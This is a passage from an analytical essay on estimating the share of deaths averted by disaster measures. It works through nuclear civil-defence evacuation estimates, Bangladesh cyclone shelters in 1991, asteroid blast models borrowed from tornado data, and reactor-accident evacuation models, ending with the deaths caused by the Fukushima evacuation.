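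Charles Estes, an official in the Pentagon's policy office, later confirmed this, describing the 80 percent as "an entering assumption rather than one of the study's analytically derived findings". The survival assumptions came from a survey of civil defence programme managers, academics and contractors' staff, so people who worked on the programme helped supply the number officials then used to defend it. Members of Congress and other officials quoted the 80 percent as a finding in the 1980s.

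The 80 percent figure also changed meaning. Estes used it for the share of people in the target areas who would leave and survive, while FEMA used it for the share of the whole population that would survive. In the Oak Ridge report, Estes's figure leads to national survival of 90 percent.

Accounts of CRP-2B also give a death toll of 85 to 125 million, which is inconsistent with 80 percent survival. The United States had about 218 million people in 1976, so 80 percent survival would mean about 44 million deaths, whereas 85 to 125 million deaths would leave only 43 to 61 percent alive. The higher toll probably applies to people who stay in the cities. Its upper end equals the number of people Haaland and colleagues place inside the 2-psi circles if nobody evacuates. Someone may have counted all of them as dead, although many people would survive a blast of 2 psi.

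Two years after the Oak Ridge report, *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs* (Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge, 1978), a study for the DCPA, did calculate survival. It estimated that a large attack in the mid-1980s would kill 60 to 80 percent of the population under the existing programme. With relocation, the attack would kill about 10 percent, or 20 to 30 percent if the Soviet Union targeted the evacuees. FEMA's figure of 40 percent survival matches the favourable end of the range for the existing programme, and its figure of 80 percent matches the favourable end of the range for relocation with evacuees targeted.

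A model could produce 80 percent survival only with generous inputs. The study assumed at least a week of preparation before the president ordered people to move. Its view of public behaviour came from workshops where social scientists said that Americans would cooperate overwhelmingly, partly because people had cooperated in evacuations from natural disasters. Coverage was still an unverified input, and the United States had never attempted an evacuation close to this scale.

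### Four assumptions behind the Soviet estimates

American analysts also tried to estimate how well the Soviet Union could protect its own people, because Soviet planners had prepared evacuation on a larger scale. Each urban resident had an assigned area on a collective farm, and each farmer had a list of the people he was to take in. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, compared estimates from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the aircraft and missile manufacturer Boeing, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The table converts Boeing's percentages into numbers of people using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

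| Source | Conditions | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Worst case | Well over 100 million dead or injured |
| CIA | A few days to evacuate and shelter | More than 50% fewer casualties |
| CIA | A week to prepare | "Low tens of millions" dead or injured |
| Boeing | A day's walk from the cities, no shelters | 27% dead (70 million) |
| Boeing | A day's walk, hasty shelters | 4% dead (10 million) |
| Boeing | Full evacuation, no fallout protection | 8% dead (21 million) |
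| Boeing | Full evacuation, hasty shelters | 2% dead (5 million) |
| ACDA | Evacuation, evacuees not targeted | 25–35 million dead |
| ACDA | Evacuation, evacuees targeted | About 50 million dead |
| ACDA | Full evacuation, reserve weapons and ground bursts used against evacuees | 70–85 million dead |

The highest death toll is about 16 times the lowest, and both assume that the evacuation succeeds completely. The CIA's figures also count injured people, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

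The CIA's cases differ in warning time. If its worst case is 100 million casualties and "low tens of millions" means 20 to 30 million, evacuation would avert a little over 50 percent of casualties with a few days' warning and 70 to 80 percent with a week's. With no warning, it would avert none. Some analysts expected a long crisis before any nuclear war, while others thought a war was more likely to begin through error or miscalculation, before anyone had ordered an evacuation.

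An estimate for a complete evacuation therefore has to be multiplied by the chance of completing one. If half of all possible wars began without enough warning, and each would kill the same number of people without an evacuation, FEMA's averted share would fall from 67 to 33 percent. This calculation leaves out wars that begin while people are on the roads, when more people might die than if they had stayed at home, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Americans might well have had less time to evacuate than Soviet citizens, since a president might have given the order only after the Soviet Union had begun evacuating its own cities.

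Boeing's results vary partly because they assume different degrees of dispersal. A day's walk would scatter a city's people over a circle with a radius of about 30 miles. Fully carrying out the official plans would disperse them much more widely and cut deaths among people without shelters from 27 to 8 percent. The analysts disagreed about whether Soviet officials could do this. The plans looked thorough, but sceptics expected some people to leave on schedule, others to leave late, and some places to be in chaos.

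Digging shelters makes an even larger difference. In Boeing's estimates, hasty shelters cut deaths from 27 to 4 percent of the population after a day's walk and from 8 to 2 percent after a full evacuation. They save 23 percent of the population in the first case and 6 percent in the second. Because the benefit of shelters depends on how far people have already moved, an analyst can't add a single efficacy figure for shelters to one for evacuation.

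Fallout can kill people far from the explosions. Haaland and colleagues give the example of Marshall, a Minnesota town more than 300 miles downwind of the nearest explosions in the CRP-2B attack. A person outdoors there would receive about 2,500 roentgens in four days, and 400 to 450 roentgens kill half of those exposed. A house with a protection factor of 3 would reduce the dose to more than 800 roentgens, and a factor of 10 would reduce it to about 250. An evacuee from Minneapolis who reached Marshall but found no good shelter would escape the blast but die of radiation.

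Oak Ridge National Laboratory found in tests that American families could build adequate shelters in 24 to 36 hours if given tools and instructions. The Center for Defense Information doubted that there would be enough materials. By its figures, a shelter for five people could take 150 to 250 logs. Both may be right, because the tests involved only a few families and did not show whether tens of millions of people could be supplied at once. Frozen or muddy ground would also make digging harder. ACDA assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of Soviet evacuees would have little protection from fallout.

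That assumption can't explain the whole gap between ACDA's and Boeing's estimates. Even ACDA's lowest figure, 25 million deaths, is about 10 percent of the Soviet population, while Boeing estimated that only 8 percent would die with no fallout protection. The two studies probably also assumed different attacks.

### An attacker who adapts

Unlike a storm, an enemy with spare missiles can target the places people have evacuated to. ACDA's three results show how much this retargeting matters. Converting them into shares of deaths averted requires a baseline, and this section uses a round 100 million deaths as an illustration.

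| American attack | Soviet deaths | Averted share |
|---|---|---|
| Original targets only | 25–35 million | 65–75% |
| Evacuees also targeted | 50 million | 50% |
| Reserve weapons and ground bursts used against evacuees | 70–85 million | 15–30% |

In the last row, the Soviet Union carries out the same evacuation plan perfectly but loses most of the benefit, because efficacy here depends on the attacker's choices as well as on the plan. ACDA made the same point about blast shelters in cities. The shelters might cut deaths by a fifth, but the United States could cancel that gain by aiming more weapons at the cities.

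The study by Sullivan and colleagues found a smaller effect for the United States. Its ranges imply that relocation averts 83 to 88 percent of deaths if the Soviet Union ignores the evacuees and 50 to 75 percent if it targets them with complete knowledge of the relocation plans. Boeing was more optimistic about an attack designed to kill as many people as possible through fallout. It estimated that 70 to 75 percent of Americans would die without evacuation, about 30 percent after a full evacuation without shelters, and about 13 percent after one with hasty shelters. However, Boeing assumed that the United States strikes first and the Soviet Union retaliates with only its surviving weapons, so an attack with the full arsenal could kill more.

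Whether an attacker would target evacuees depends on its aims. American planners ranked population centres last among likely Soviet targets, after military bases, military-supporting industry and other industry. An attacker with those priorities has little reason to use weapons on farmland, which makes the higher survival estimates more plausible. ACDA's worst case applies, in the words of *The Effects of Nuclear War*, "if the objective is to kill people".

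A planner who doesn't know the enemy's aim should calculate H1 for each plausible response to the evacuation and report the results separately. Quoting only the figure for an attacker who ignores the evacuation leaves out the possibility of an attack on the evacuees. FEMA's 80 percent figure doesn't have this problem, since it is lower than the survival estimated for an attack that leaves evacuees alone. But people who heard it couldn't tell which attack it assumed.

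### What happens to the injured

Most of these estimates count a badly burned person as a survivor. In *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (1986), Herbert Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford University, examined what would happen to such people after the CRP-2B attack. He began with FEMA's estimate of 93 million survivors, about 32 million of them injured.

He then compared the number of injured with the medical care that would remain. About 87 percent of doctors worked in urban areas, and he assumed all of them would be dead or incapacitated. That left 48,000 doctors, or one for every 663 injured people. He expected 17.6 million people to need a hospital bed and about 273,000 beds to remain, or 64 patients per bed. The shortage of blood would be worse, with about 14,000 units of whole blood on hand and some 64 million needed.

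Abrams estimated that 93 million people would survive, 61 million of them uninjured and 32 million injured. Later accounts sometimes report that he found only 60 million survivors, but he did not predict that all the injured would die. In Hiroshima, 21 percent of the injured died between the second and twentieth days after the bomb. Abrams applied this rate to his 32 million injured and got 6.7 million people likely to die in that period. Subtracting them leaves about 86 million survivors, or 38 percent of the 1980 population instead of 41 percent. If all the injured died, 27 percent would be left.

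He evidently assumed that the cities had not been evacuated, since he treats most city dwellers as casualties and his starting figure of 41 percent is very close to the 40 percent that FEMA gave for an attack without evacuation. Comparing his 61 million with FEMA's 80 percent therefore mixes the effect of poor medical care with the much larger effect of staying in the cities.

Some of his analysis would also apply after an evacuation. Evacuated doctors would have to leave their hospitals behind, and about three-quarters of hospital beds were in urban areas. Far fewer evacuees would have burns and crushed limbs, but anyone with radiation sickness, diabetes or heart disease would need care that the host areas had never had to provide. According to the Oak Ridge report, survival also depended on starting grain shipments within two or three weeks to prevent large-scale starvation in some areas.

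### Reassurance

The sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) used plans like these to ask why organisations plan for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. His book *Mission Improbable* examines plans for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating people after reactor meltdowns and cleaning up huge oil spills, which he calls "fantasy documents". In his account, they present reassuring rhetoric as expert prediction, although it may be impossible to get the facts to support that prediction, and the public takes them as promises that the organisation can keep. Clarke concludes that society would be safer if organisations could admit their limits.

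In 1981, as part of its public information programme, FEMA sent more than 5,000 civil defence offices a set of fifteen newspaper articles to print in a crisis. The last assured readers that, with reasonable protective measures, the country could recover within a relatively few years. FEMA estimated that these articles and its television films could save an additional 8 to 12 percent of the population, or 18 to 27 million people, although nobody had any experience on which to base such a number.

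Clarke's argument helps explain why the 80 percent figure lasted so long, but it is weaker evidence that evacuation would fail, because a plan can reassure the public and still get people out of a city. The objection applies most strongly to the precise percentage, which made a guess about human behaviour look like a calculation. Other parts of the government were less confident. *The Effects of Nuclear War* questions whether people would behave as the computer models assumed, and it suggests that evacuating the corridor from Boston to Washington might be impossible. It also states that "no one at all thinks" the United States has an effective civil defence.

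### The defenders' reply

Supporters of crisis relocation had two good arguments that did not depend on the 80 percent figure. The first was that people would flee in a crisis whatever the government did. The Texas Observer (1980) reported their view that, without a plan, frightened crowds would pour into the countryside with no orderly routes, no shelters ready and little food or lodging. In a survey cited in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, many Americans said they would leave on their own in a severe crisis, which supports the premise, as does the flight from Three Mile Island.

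This is a strong reason to plan routes and host areas, but it also weakens FEMA's comparison. If many people would leave anyway, the plan should be compared with a disorderly evacuation. Suppose half of the people the plan would save would get out safely without it. Survival without the plan is then 60 percent instead of 40, so the plan cuts deaths from 40 to 20 percent of the population and averts 50 percent of deaths instead of 67.

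The other argument for the plans was their low cost, since most of the spending on an evacuation comes only when someone orders it. The Reagan administration's whole civil defence programme was to cost $4.2 billion over seven years, though the Center for Defense Information thought the eventual cost could exceed $10 billion. At the $5 million per life used in the gas example, a $4.2 billion programme has to save 840 lives in expectation. By FEMA's figures, it would save about 90 million lives if war came, so it breaks even at a probability of war of roughly 1 in 100,000. Even if the 80 percent figure was far too high and the programme saved only a hundredth as many people, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 1,000.

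That calculation treats the probability of war as fixed, but the most serious dispute was over whether civil defense would change it. *The New Case for Civil Defense*, published by the Heritage Foundation in 1984, argued that American preparations would help deter an attack, because the Soviet Union might otherwise believe it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The Center for Defense Information had warned in 1982 that preparing to survive a nuclear war would stimulate fears that make one more likely. Carrying out an evacuation is more dangerous than planning one, since the other side could easily take it as preparation for a first strike.

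The size of the averted share determines how much of this danger is tolerable. If p is the probability of war without an evacuation and p′ the probability with one, evacuation reduces expected deaths only when

p′ / p < 1 / (1 − A)

If evacuation averts two-thirds of deaths, as in FEMA's estimate, ordering one would save lives on average unless it more than tripled the chance of war. If it averts only 15 percent, as in ACDA's worst case, raising the chance of war by about 18 percent would cancel the benefit.

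## Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh in 1991

The estimates for nuclear attack come from models, because nobody has tested a fallout shelter or a mass evacuation in a nuclear war. Cyclone shelters have been used in real storms, and after the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, researchers counted the survivors and the dead.

On the night of 29 April 1991, a cyclone hit the south-east coast of Bangladesh. *The Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991*, an account by the American foreign aid agency USAID, reports winds of up to 210 kilometres per hour and a storm surge (seawater driven ashore by the cyclone) of more than six metres. The surge covered small islands and flat coastal land where most people lived in houses of bamboo and thatch, and about 138,000 people died.

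The government and the Red Crescent Society had been building concrete shelters along the coast since the 1960s. *Health-Effects of the 1991 Bangladesh Cyclone* (Alam 1993), a UNICEF team's report, counts 300 shelters, with room for 450,000 of the 5 million people affected.

### The survey

A few weeks after the storm, Bern, Sniezek and colleagues surveyed 45 clusters of houses that had been home to 1,123 people (*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, 1993). Nearly 22 percent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The death rate was 26 percent among children under ten and 31 percent among women over 40. The sample was not random, so the rates describe only these clusters.

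The buildings' efficacy was therefore 100 percent in this sample, but the share of deaths averted also depends on coverage. Alam's report, which appears to describe the same 1,123 people, gives a death rate of 14 percent for the whole group, or about 157 deaths. If everyone who died was outside, and 22 percent of the people outside died, then about 715 people were outside and 408 were in a sturdy building.

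If the 408 would otherwise have died at the same rate as everyone else, the buildings prevented about 90 deaths. The averted share is then 90 / (157 + 90), or 36 percent, which equals the coverage. The two are always equal when a measure works perfectly and the people it reaches would otherwise face the same risk as everyone else.

### Who reached a building

The weak point is the assumption of equal risk. People who reached a building may have differed from the rest in ways that would have helped them survive anyway (selection bias). *Cyclone Aftermath*, a chapter by Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues that brings together several studies of the storm, describes how this could happen. Most people did not move until the water was in their courtyard. One shelter had no raised road leading to it, and by then only a few adults could swim there, while children, older people and many women could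 not.

Among the 2,000 households surveyed, people aged 15 to 49 died at about a quarter of the rate of children under 15. Strong adults were more likely to survive without a shelter, so a shelter filled with them saves fewer lives than its headcount suggests. Khankhanabad, where very few people heard the cyclone warning, had the highest death rate of the districts studied.

The table applies invented values to the 408 people in the buildings to show how much each difference could matter.

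| Assumption about the 408 people | Death rate without a building | Deaths prevented | Averted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as the people outside | 22% | 90 | 36% |
| Half lived on higher ground, where 10% would have died | 16% | 65 | 29% |
| Stronger, so half as likely to drown | 11% | 45 | 22% |
| Warned earlier, so a quarter would have escaped some other way | 16.5% | 67 | 30% |
| On more dangerous ground, with half as much risk again | 33% | 135 | 46% |

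If the sheltered people had all three advantages, the averted share would fall to about 13 percent. The last row allows for selection in the opposite direction. Chowdhury and colleagues found more purpose-built shelters per person on the offshore islands than on the mainland coast, because earlier cyclones had done more damage there. Some of the people in shelters therefore came from the most dangerous places, and comparing them with people on the mainland would understate the benefit of the shelters.

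An earlier storm shows how much differences in terrain may affect death tolls. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (1986) compared two islands and called the comparison a natural experiment. The families studied lost 40 percent of their members on Urir Char, which had no shelters, and 3.4 percent on Sandwip, which had at least eight. Taken at face value, these figures imply that shelters averted more than 90 percent of the deaths. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Bangladesh debates resettling stricken area* reported that the worst-hit land was very flat, newly formed and almost without trees. Even in 1991, the areas that Chowdhury and colleagues studied had one shelter for every 7,700 people, each built for up to 2,000, so only about a quarter of the population could fit. Shelters with so little room could hardly have averted nine-tenths of the deaths on Sandwip by themselves. Other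 sturdy buildings may account for part of the difference, and safer ground probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Households with nobody left

A household survey also tends to miss families in which everyone died, unless neighbours report them. This survivor bias was a real risk in 1991 because, according to USAID, the storm killed everyone on some small islands.

Survivor bias can make a survey understate the number of lives saved while slightly overstating the share of deaths averted. Suppose the survey missed six households whose 50 members all died without reaching a building. Adding them raises the deaths from 157 to 207 and the death rate outside the buildings from 22 to 27 percent. At the higher rate, the buildings prevented about 111 deaths instead of 90. But the averted share falls from 36 to 35 percent, because adding the missing people also lowers the proportion of people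 who reached a building.

### Purpose-built shelters and other buildings

The 36 percent covers every brick or concrete building, including schools, offices and private houses. A government deciding whether to build more shelters needs to know what the purpose-built ones added. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated this from a survey of 11 unions (small rural districts). They found 25 purpose-built shelters, six of which were artificial hills without a building. They also found that 75,000 people had taken refuge in or on 795 other structures, including the roofs of concrete latrines.

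Nearly half the population had found no shelter, and the researchers estimated that this group died at twice the average rate. They applied that rate to the people in purpose-built shelters and concluded that there would have been 20 percent more deaths without the shelters. By this estimate, the shelters averted 0.2 / 1.2, or 17 percent, of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and the gap between them widens as a measure becomes more effective. If a measure averts half of all deaths, the toll would have been 100 percent higher without it.

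The same figures imply that about a tenth of the people were in purpose-built shelters and about four-tenths were in other buildings. By the researchers' method, the other buildings prevented roughly four times as many deaths as the shelters. This affects the baseline because some people in the shelters would have gone to a school or a neighbour's brick house if the shelters had not existed. If half of the people in the shelters would have done so, the shelters prevented half as many deaths as estimated, and their averted share falls from 17 to 9 percent.

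Shelters also caused some deaths, though very few compared with the number of people they protected. Eight people, five of them children, suffocated in overcrowded shelters on the night of the storm. Another 16 died in shelters over the following weeks, from causes such as diarrhoea and pneumonia. Bern and colleagues recorded no deaths inside sturdy buildings, but their sample was much smaller.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated that averting a death costs about $80. They considered a full shelter for 2,000 people in a union where 413 of every 1,000 unsheltered people died, which would save 826 lives in one storm. That is close to a best case. In their household survey of 12 badly hit unions, the overall death rate was 105 per 1,000. Doubling that to estimate the rate among unsheltered people gives 210 per 1,000 and raises the cost to about $160 per death averted. Even if selection bias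 and half-empty shelters made the true cost ten times higher, it would be far below the $5 million per life in the gas example. The case for building shelters is therefore much more secure than any estimate of the averted share.

### From villages to the whole coast

Relief officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that shelters had helped at least 350,000 people survive, but this is the number of people sheltered, most of whom would have lived anyway. At the 22 percent death rate in the survey by Bern and colleagues, the shelters would have saved about 77,000 people. But that survey covered badly hit villages. The 138,000 deaths among all 5 million people affected imply a death rate of about 3 percent outside the shelters, at which the shelters would have saved about 10,000. The true number depends on how many of the 350,000 were in the path of the surge.

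The government counted 131,539 deaths from the cyclone, while Chowdhury and colleagues estimated 67,226. They had found about half as many deaths on the island of Kutubdia as the government had, and they applied the same correction to the whole country. If the death toll would have been one-fifth higher without shelters, the shelters saved about 26,000 lives by the government's count and 13,000 by the lower estimate. In both cases they averted 17 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, because an error in the death toll changes the estimate of deaths prevented by the same proportion.

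### Comparing one cyclone with another

Many accounts use the decline in cyclone deaths since 1970 as evidence that shelters save lives. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* gives the death tolls for 1970, 1991 and 2007, and credits a shelter programme with helping to reduce them greatly. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues use a higher figure for 1970, 500,000 deaths.

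| Year | Cyclone | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Bhola | 300,000–500,000 |
| 1991 | Gorky | 138,866 |
| 2007 | Sidr | 4,234 |
| 2017 | Mora | 6 |

Using the 1970 death toll as the baseline for 2007 implies that about 99 percent of deaths were averted. This would be correct only if the two storms had been equally dangerous and nothing except shelters had changed. The cyclone of May 1994 shows how much the death toll can depend on the storm. It killed almost 200 people on land and perhaps 300 fishermen at sea, only three years after the 1991 disaster. The UN refugee agency's *Cyclone alert!* (1994) attributes the low toll to planning, coordination and "sheer luck". A cyclone may come ashore where few people live, or at low tide, when the same surge floods less land.

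Differences between storms matter especially because a few storms cause most of the deaths. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* (Doocy, Dick et al., 2013) reports that two storms, Gorky and the 2008 cyclone Nargis in Myanmar, caused two-thirds of all cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009. A country can go decades without such a storm, and its low death toll will look like a success even if its shelters don't work.

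Comparing the 1991 cyclone with the one in 1970 is fairer, since Chowdhury and colleagues describe their wind speeds and surge heights as similar. The 1991 cyclone killed about 161,000 fewer people, if the 1970 toll was 300,000. If one-fifth more people would have died in 1991 without purpose-built shelters, the shelters account for about 28,000 of that difference, or 17 percent. The rest must come from other changes or from errors in the counts. By 1991 Bangladesh had satellite-based warnings, more than 20,000 Red Crescent volunteers to spread them, and coastal embankments that held back the first rush of water, although several collapsed.

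Haque and colleagues also attribute the longer decline in deaths to evacuation plans, replanted forests and greater public awareness. Housing has improved too. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports that the share of people in its sample living in brick or partly brick houses rose from 3 to 17 percent. Wealth probably contributes to several of these changes, and Doocy and colleagues found that storms with 100 or more deaths tended to strike poorer countries. Because these changes happened over the same decades, the national death tolls alone can't show how much each contributed.

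### Tornado death rates applied to asteroids

Some disasters have no recorded death counts, so analysts borrow death rates from a hazard that has them. In *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017) estimated deaths from an asteroid's wind blast using the EF0 to EF5 scale that American meteorologists use for tornadoes. For each class, they assumed what share of people outdoors and indoors the wind would harm, and what share of those harmed would die. They also assumed that 22 percent of the world's population is outdoors at any moment.

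| Class | Harmed, outdoors / indoors | Killed among those harmed, outdoors / indoors | Killed, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | 10% / 1% | 5% / 5% | 0.15% |
| EF3 | 80% / 30% | 30% / 20% | 10% |
| EF5 | 95% / 50% | 50% / 40% | 26% |

Rumpf and colleagues compared these results with tornado data. In an area where winds averaged EF3 strength, 2.1 percent of the people had died. They multiplied this rate by three because an unforeseen asteroid would arrive without warning, basing the factor on two earlier studies of how much warnings reduce deaths. They multiplied it again by 1.5 because housing in most of the world is weaker than in the United States, but this factor is an assumption not based on any study. The result is about 9.5 percent, close to the 10 percent in the table. The paper also gives the observed rate as 2.5 percent, but this is probably a slip, because it would produce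 about 11 percent instead of the "over 9%" the paper reports.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adjusted rate rises from 6 percent with a housing factor of 1 to 19 percent with a factor of 3. The check for EF5 has even less support, because it starts from another model's assumption that 10 percent of people indoors would die. Rumpf and colleagues halved this to 5 percent in response to criticism that it was too high, then applied the same two factors to get 22.5 percent. Without the halving, the result would be 45 percent.

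The tornado data also imply what share of deaths a warning averts. If a warning divides deaths by three, it averts 67 percent. This percentage is the same across housing types if worse housing raises deaths by the same factor with and without a warning. It probably varies in practice, because a warning saves people only if they have somewhere safe to go. American families can often go to a basement or a solid building. In the Bangladesh survey, 95 percent of people had received a warning at least four hours before the cyclone struck, yet 14 percent of the whole group, including those who weren't warned, died.

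## Evacuation after a reactor accident

Very few people died from using cyclone shelters in Bangladesh, so harm caused by the response barely affected estimates of the shelters' benefit. Evacuating people after a reactor accident can do much more harm. In March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but many elderly people died because of the evacuation. The models that American regulators use to plan for reactor accidents leave out these deaths.

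### From a damaged reactor to a death toll

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a chain of models similar to the one for fallout from a bomb. It starts with the source term, which is how much of each radioactive element escapes and when. The next models estimate where the material lands and what dose people receive. Unlike the dose in the fallout models, this dose includes radiation from the passing cloud and from inhaled particles. An evacuation model simulates people moving away from the plant after a delay. The last step converts the doses into early deaths, mostly from bone marrow damage, and into cancers that may appear years later.

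*Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982), often called the Sandia siting study, applied such a chain to 91 American reactor sites, using a computer code called CRAC2. The NRC wanted the study as guidance on where to allow new reactors. The study tested evacuation on one example, a large reactor with the population around Indian Point, north of New York City, and New York's weather. It used the worst of five source terms, in which 67 percent of the reactor's cesium and 45 percent of its iodine escape. The release begins an hour and a half after the accident starts and half an hour after the plant's staff give a warning.

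In the study's standard case, everyone within 10 miles leaves at 10 miles per hour, directly away from the reactor. The delay before they leave is one hour in 30 percent of cases, three hours in 40 percent and five hours in 30 percent. These weights came from records of real evacuations. According to an earlier study for the NRC, the records cover 64 evacuations, most of them from transport accidents, floods or hurricanes, so the delays are a proxy for those in a reactor accident. Even people who leave after one hour set off half an hour after the release has begun.

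| Response within 10 miles | Average early deaths | Averted share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | – |
| Evacuation after 5 hours, at 1 mph | 1,900 | 47% |
| Evacuation after 5 hours, at 10 mph | 1,400 | 61% |
| Evacuation after 3 hours, at 10 mph | 920 | 74% |
| Standard mix of delays, at 10 mph | 830 | 77% |
| Evacuation after 1 hour, at 10 mph | 180 | 95% |
| Shelter, then leave 24 hours after the cloud passes | 1,200 | 67% |
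| Shelter, then leave 6 hours after the cloud passes | 560 | 84% |

Leaving sooner saves more lives than driving faster. Cutting the delay before evacuation from five hours to one saves 1,220 lives, while raising the evacuation speed from 1 to 10 miles per hour saves 500. Sheltering first and then leaving within six hours also saves more lives than the standard evacuation, but only where most buildings have basements. Where few do, 1,200 people die instead of 560.

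The assumption that nobody refuses to leave matters most when the evacuation is fast. If 5 percent of people within 10 miles carry on as if there had been no warning, deaths rise from 830 to about 970 in the standard case, but nearly double in the one-hour case, from 180 to about 350. The death tolls also assume that victims get supportive medical care, which raises the dose that kills half of them to 510 rads (roughly 510 rem). If thousands of people needed that care at once, many would probably not get it, and more would die.

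Deaths vary widely around these averages, depending on the weather. With no response, one release in a hundred would kill at least 18,000 people. In the worst weather the study sampled, rain washes the cloud onto a city more than 10 miles away and 57,000 people die. A faster evacuation within 10 miles saves almost none of them, because they are outside that area. Extending the evacuation to 25 miles reduces the toll to 15,000, if people from a crowded city can also leave at 10 miles per hour.

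The result is even more sensitive to the size of the release. A release a tenth as large causes about a hundredth as many early deaths. Aldrich and his co-authors warned that they might have significantly overestimated the releases. In a foreword, Robert Bernero of the NRC asked readers to quote the death tolls only with their probabilities. The NRC staff put the probability of the worst release at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the standard evacuation saves one life per reactor every 36 years on average.

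### Thirty years later

In 2007 the NRC began a project to replace the cautious assumptions of earlier studies with realistic ones. *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (Chang, Schaperow and colleagues, 2012) gives the results for two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia.

| | 1982 siting study | SOARCA |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Everyone within 10 miles moves together | Schools, hospitals, the general public and late leavers move separately |
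| Share who refuse to leave | None | 0.5% |
| Delay | 1, 3 or 5 hours | Set for each group from local emergency plans |
| Speed | 10 mph in the standard case | Based on local estimates of evacuation time |
| Cesium released | 67% in the worst release | About 2% or less |
| Early deaths | 830 on average at Indian Point | Essentially zero |

Local estimates of evacuation time have to come from traffic models, since almost no American town has evacuated because of a reactor. Under NRC guidance, planners estimate how long it would take to move 90 percent of residents and how long it would take to move all of them. Officials normally base decisions on the 90 percent figure, so a plan can seem quick even though the slowest tenth of residents would still be at home. Many of them would probably need help to move.

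World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences* reports that accidents in the new analysis develop much more slowly and release much less radioactive material than earlier studies suggested. With a release that small, the 1982 model would also have produced very few early deaths, so evacuation could avert almost none. The fall in estimated early deaths from hundreds to almost none therefore doesn't show that evacuation had improved.

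In an uncertainty analysis for Peach Bottom, the NRC found that the size and timing of the release depended most on a few technical inputs, including the chance that a relief valve fails, the life of the station's batteries and the chemical form of the cesium and iodine. The risk of early death was essentially zero even in the accidents with larger releases. In *Sequoyah SOARCA Uncertainty Analysis of a STSBO Accident*, Bixler, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a plant in Tennessee and accounted for earthquake damage to bridges, since the same earthquake could cause the accident and block the roads.

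Most of the remaining harm is cancer, and estimates of it depend on how harmful low doses are assumed to be. Regulators usually assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose (the linear no-threshold assumption). Bixler and colleagues used this assumption and tested a threshold as an alternative. In *Leave Town or Hunker Down?*, a blog post critical of American evacuation policy, Devanney estimates that ignoring low doses reduces SOARCA's cancer deaths 15- to 150-fold. Studies of exposed populations have trouble settling how harmful low doses are, because any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from the many that occur anyway.

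Neither model counts deaths caused by evacuation, which amounts to setting k to zero in the averted share. The 1982 study includes evacuation and relocation only as financial costs. The NRC defines SOARCA's health results as the risk of dying from radiation sickness and the risk of dying from a later cancer.

### Deaths after the Fukushima evacuation

The Japanese government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the Fukushima Daiichi plant to leave on the evening of 11 March 2011, and extended the order to 20 kilometres by the following evening. According to the University of Bristol, the government moved 111,000 people, about 85,000 of whom had not returned after four and a half years. Other accounts give a total of about 160,000, probably because they include people who left without an order.

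Japan's Reconstruction Agency counts about 2,300 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture. Local panels attribute these deaths to conditions in the aftermath, such as exhaustion or interrupted medical care, rather than directly to the earthquake or tsunami. Some of them would have occurred without a nuclear accident. In Miyagi and Iwate prefectures, which the tsunami hit harder, disaster-related deaths were about a tenth of direct deaths (roughly 930 compared with 9,500 in Miyagi, and 470 compared with 4,700 in Iwate). At the same ratio, Fukushima, with 1,600 direct deaths, would have had about 160 disaster-related ones, which leaves around 2,100 for the nuclear accident and the response to it. This baseline is crude because the ratio also depends on how many people lost their homes and how readily the panels certify a death.

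Evacuation most clearly harmed hospital patients. *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa, Hosoi and colleagues, 2012) reports that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation. Bedridden people had spent hours on buses without medical staff, and the patients probably died of hypothermia, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses.

Nursing homes provide better statistics because they keep records of their residents. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues studied five evacuated homes in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013) and found that residents died at 2.7 times the pre-disaster rate. That comparison also includes the effects of the earthquake and of shortages. In a 2016 study, Nomura and other colleagues instead compared evacuated residents with those who had not evacuated, and found that evacuation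 multiplied the risk of death by about 1.8. The lower figure is the better estimate of the evacuation's own effect, although homes that stayed open may have differed in other ways from homes that closed.

### The radiation avoided

The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated in its 2013 report that evacuating the 20-kilometre zone saved adults from doses of up to about 50 millisieverts, or 5 rem. Under the linear assumption, the risk of a fatal cancer is about 5 percent per sievert. If all 111,000 people whom the government moved had avoided the full 50 millisieverts, the evacuation would have prevented

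111,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 280 deaths

Most people avoided a smaller dose than that, so this is an upper limit for the first year. People who stayed for decades would have received more, but even if everyone's lifetime dose were three times as high, the total would be about 830 deaths, well below the 2,100 attributed to the accident and the response. With a baseline of 280 deaths, the averted share is about −650 percent, even if evacuation prevented all 280.

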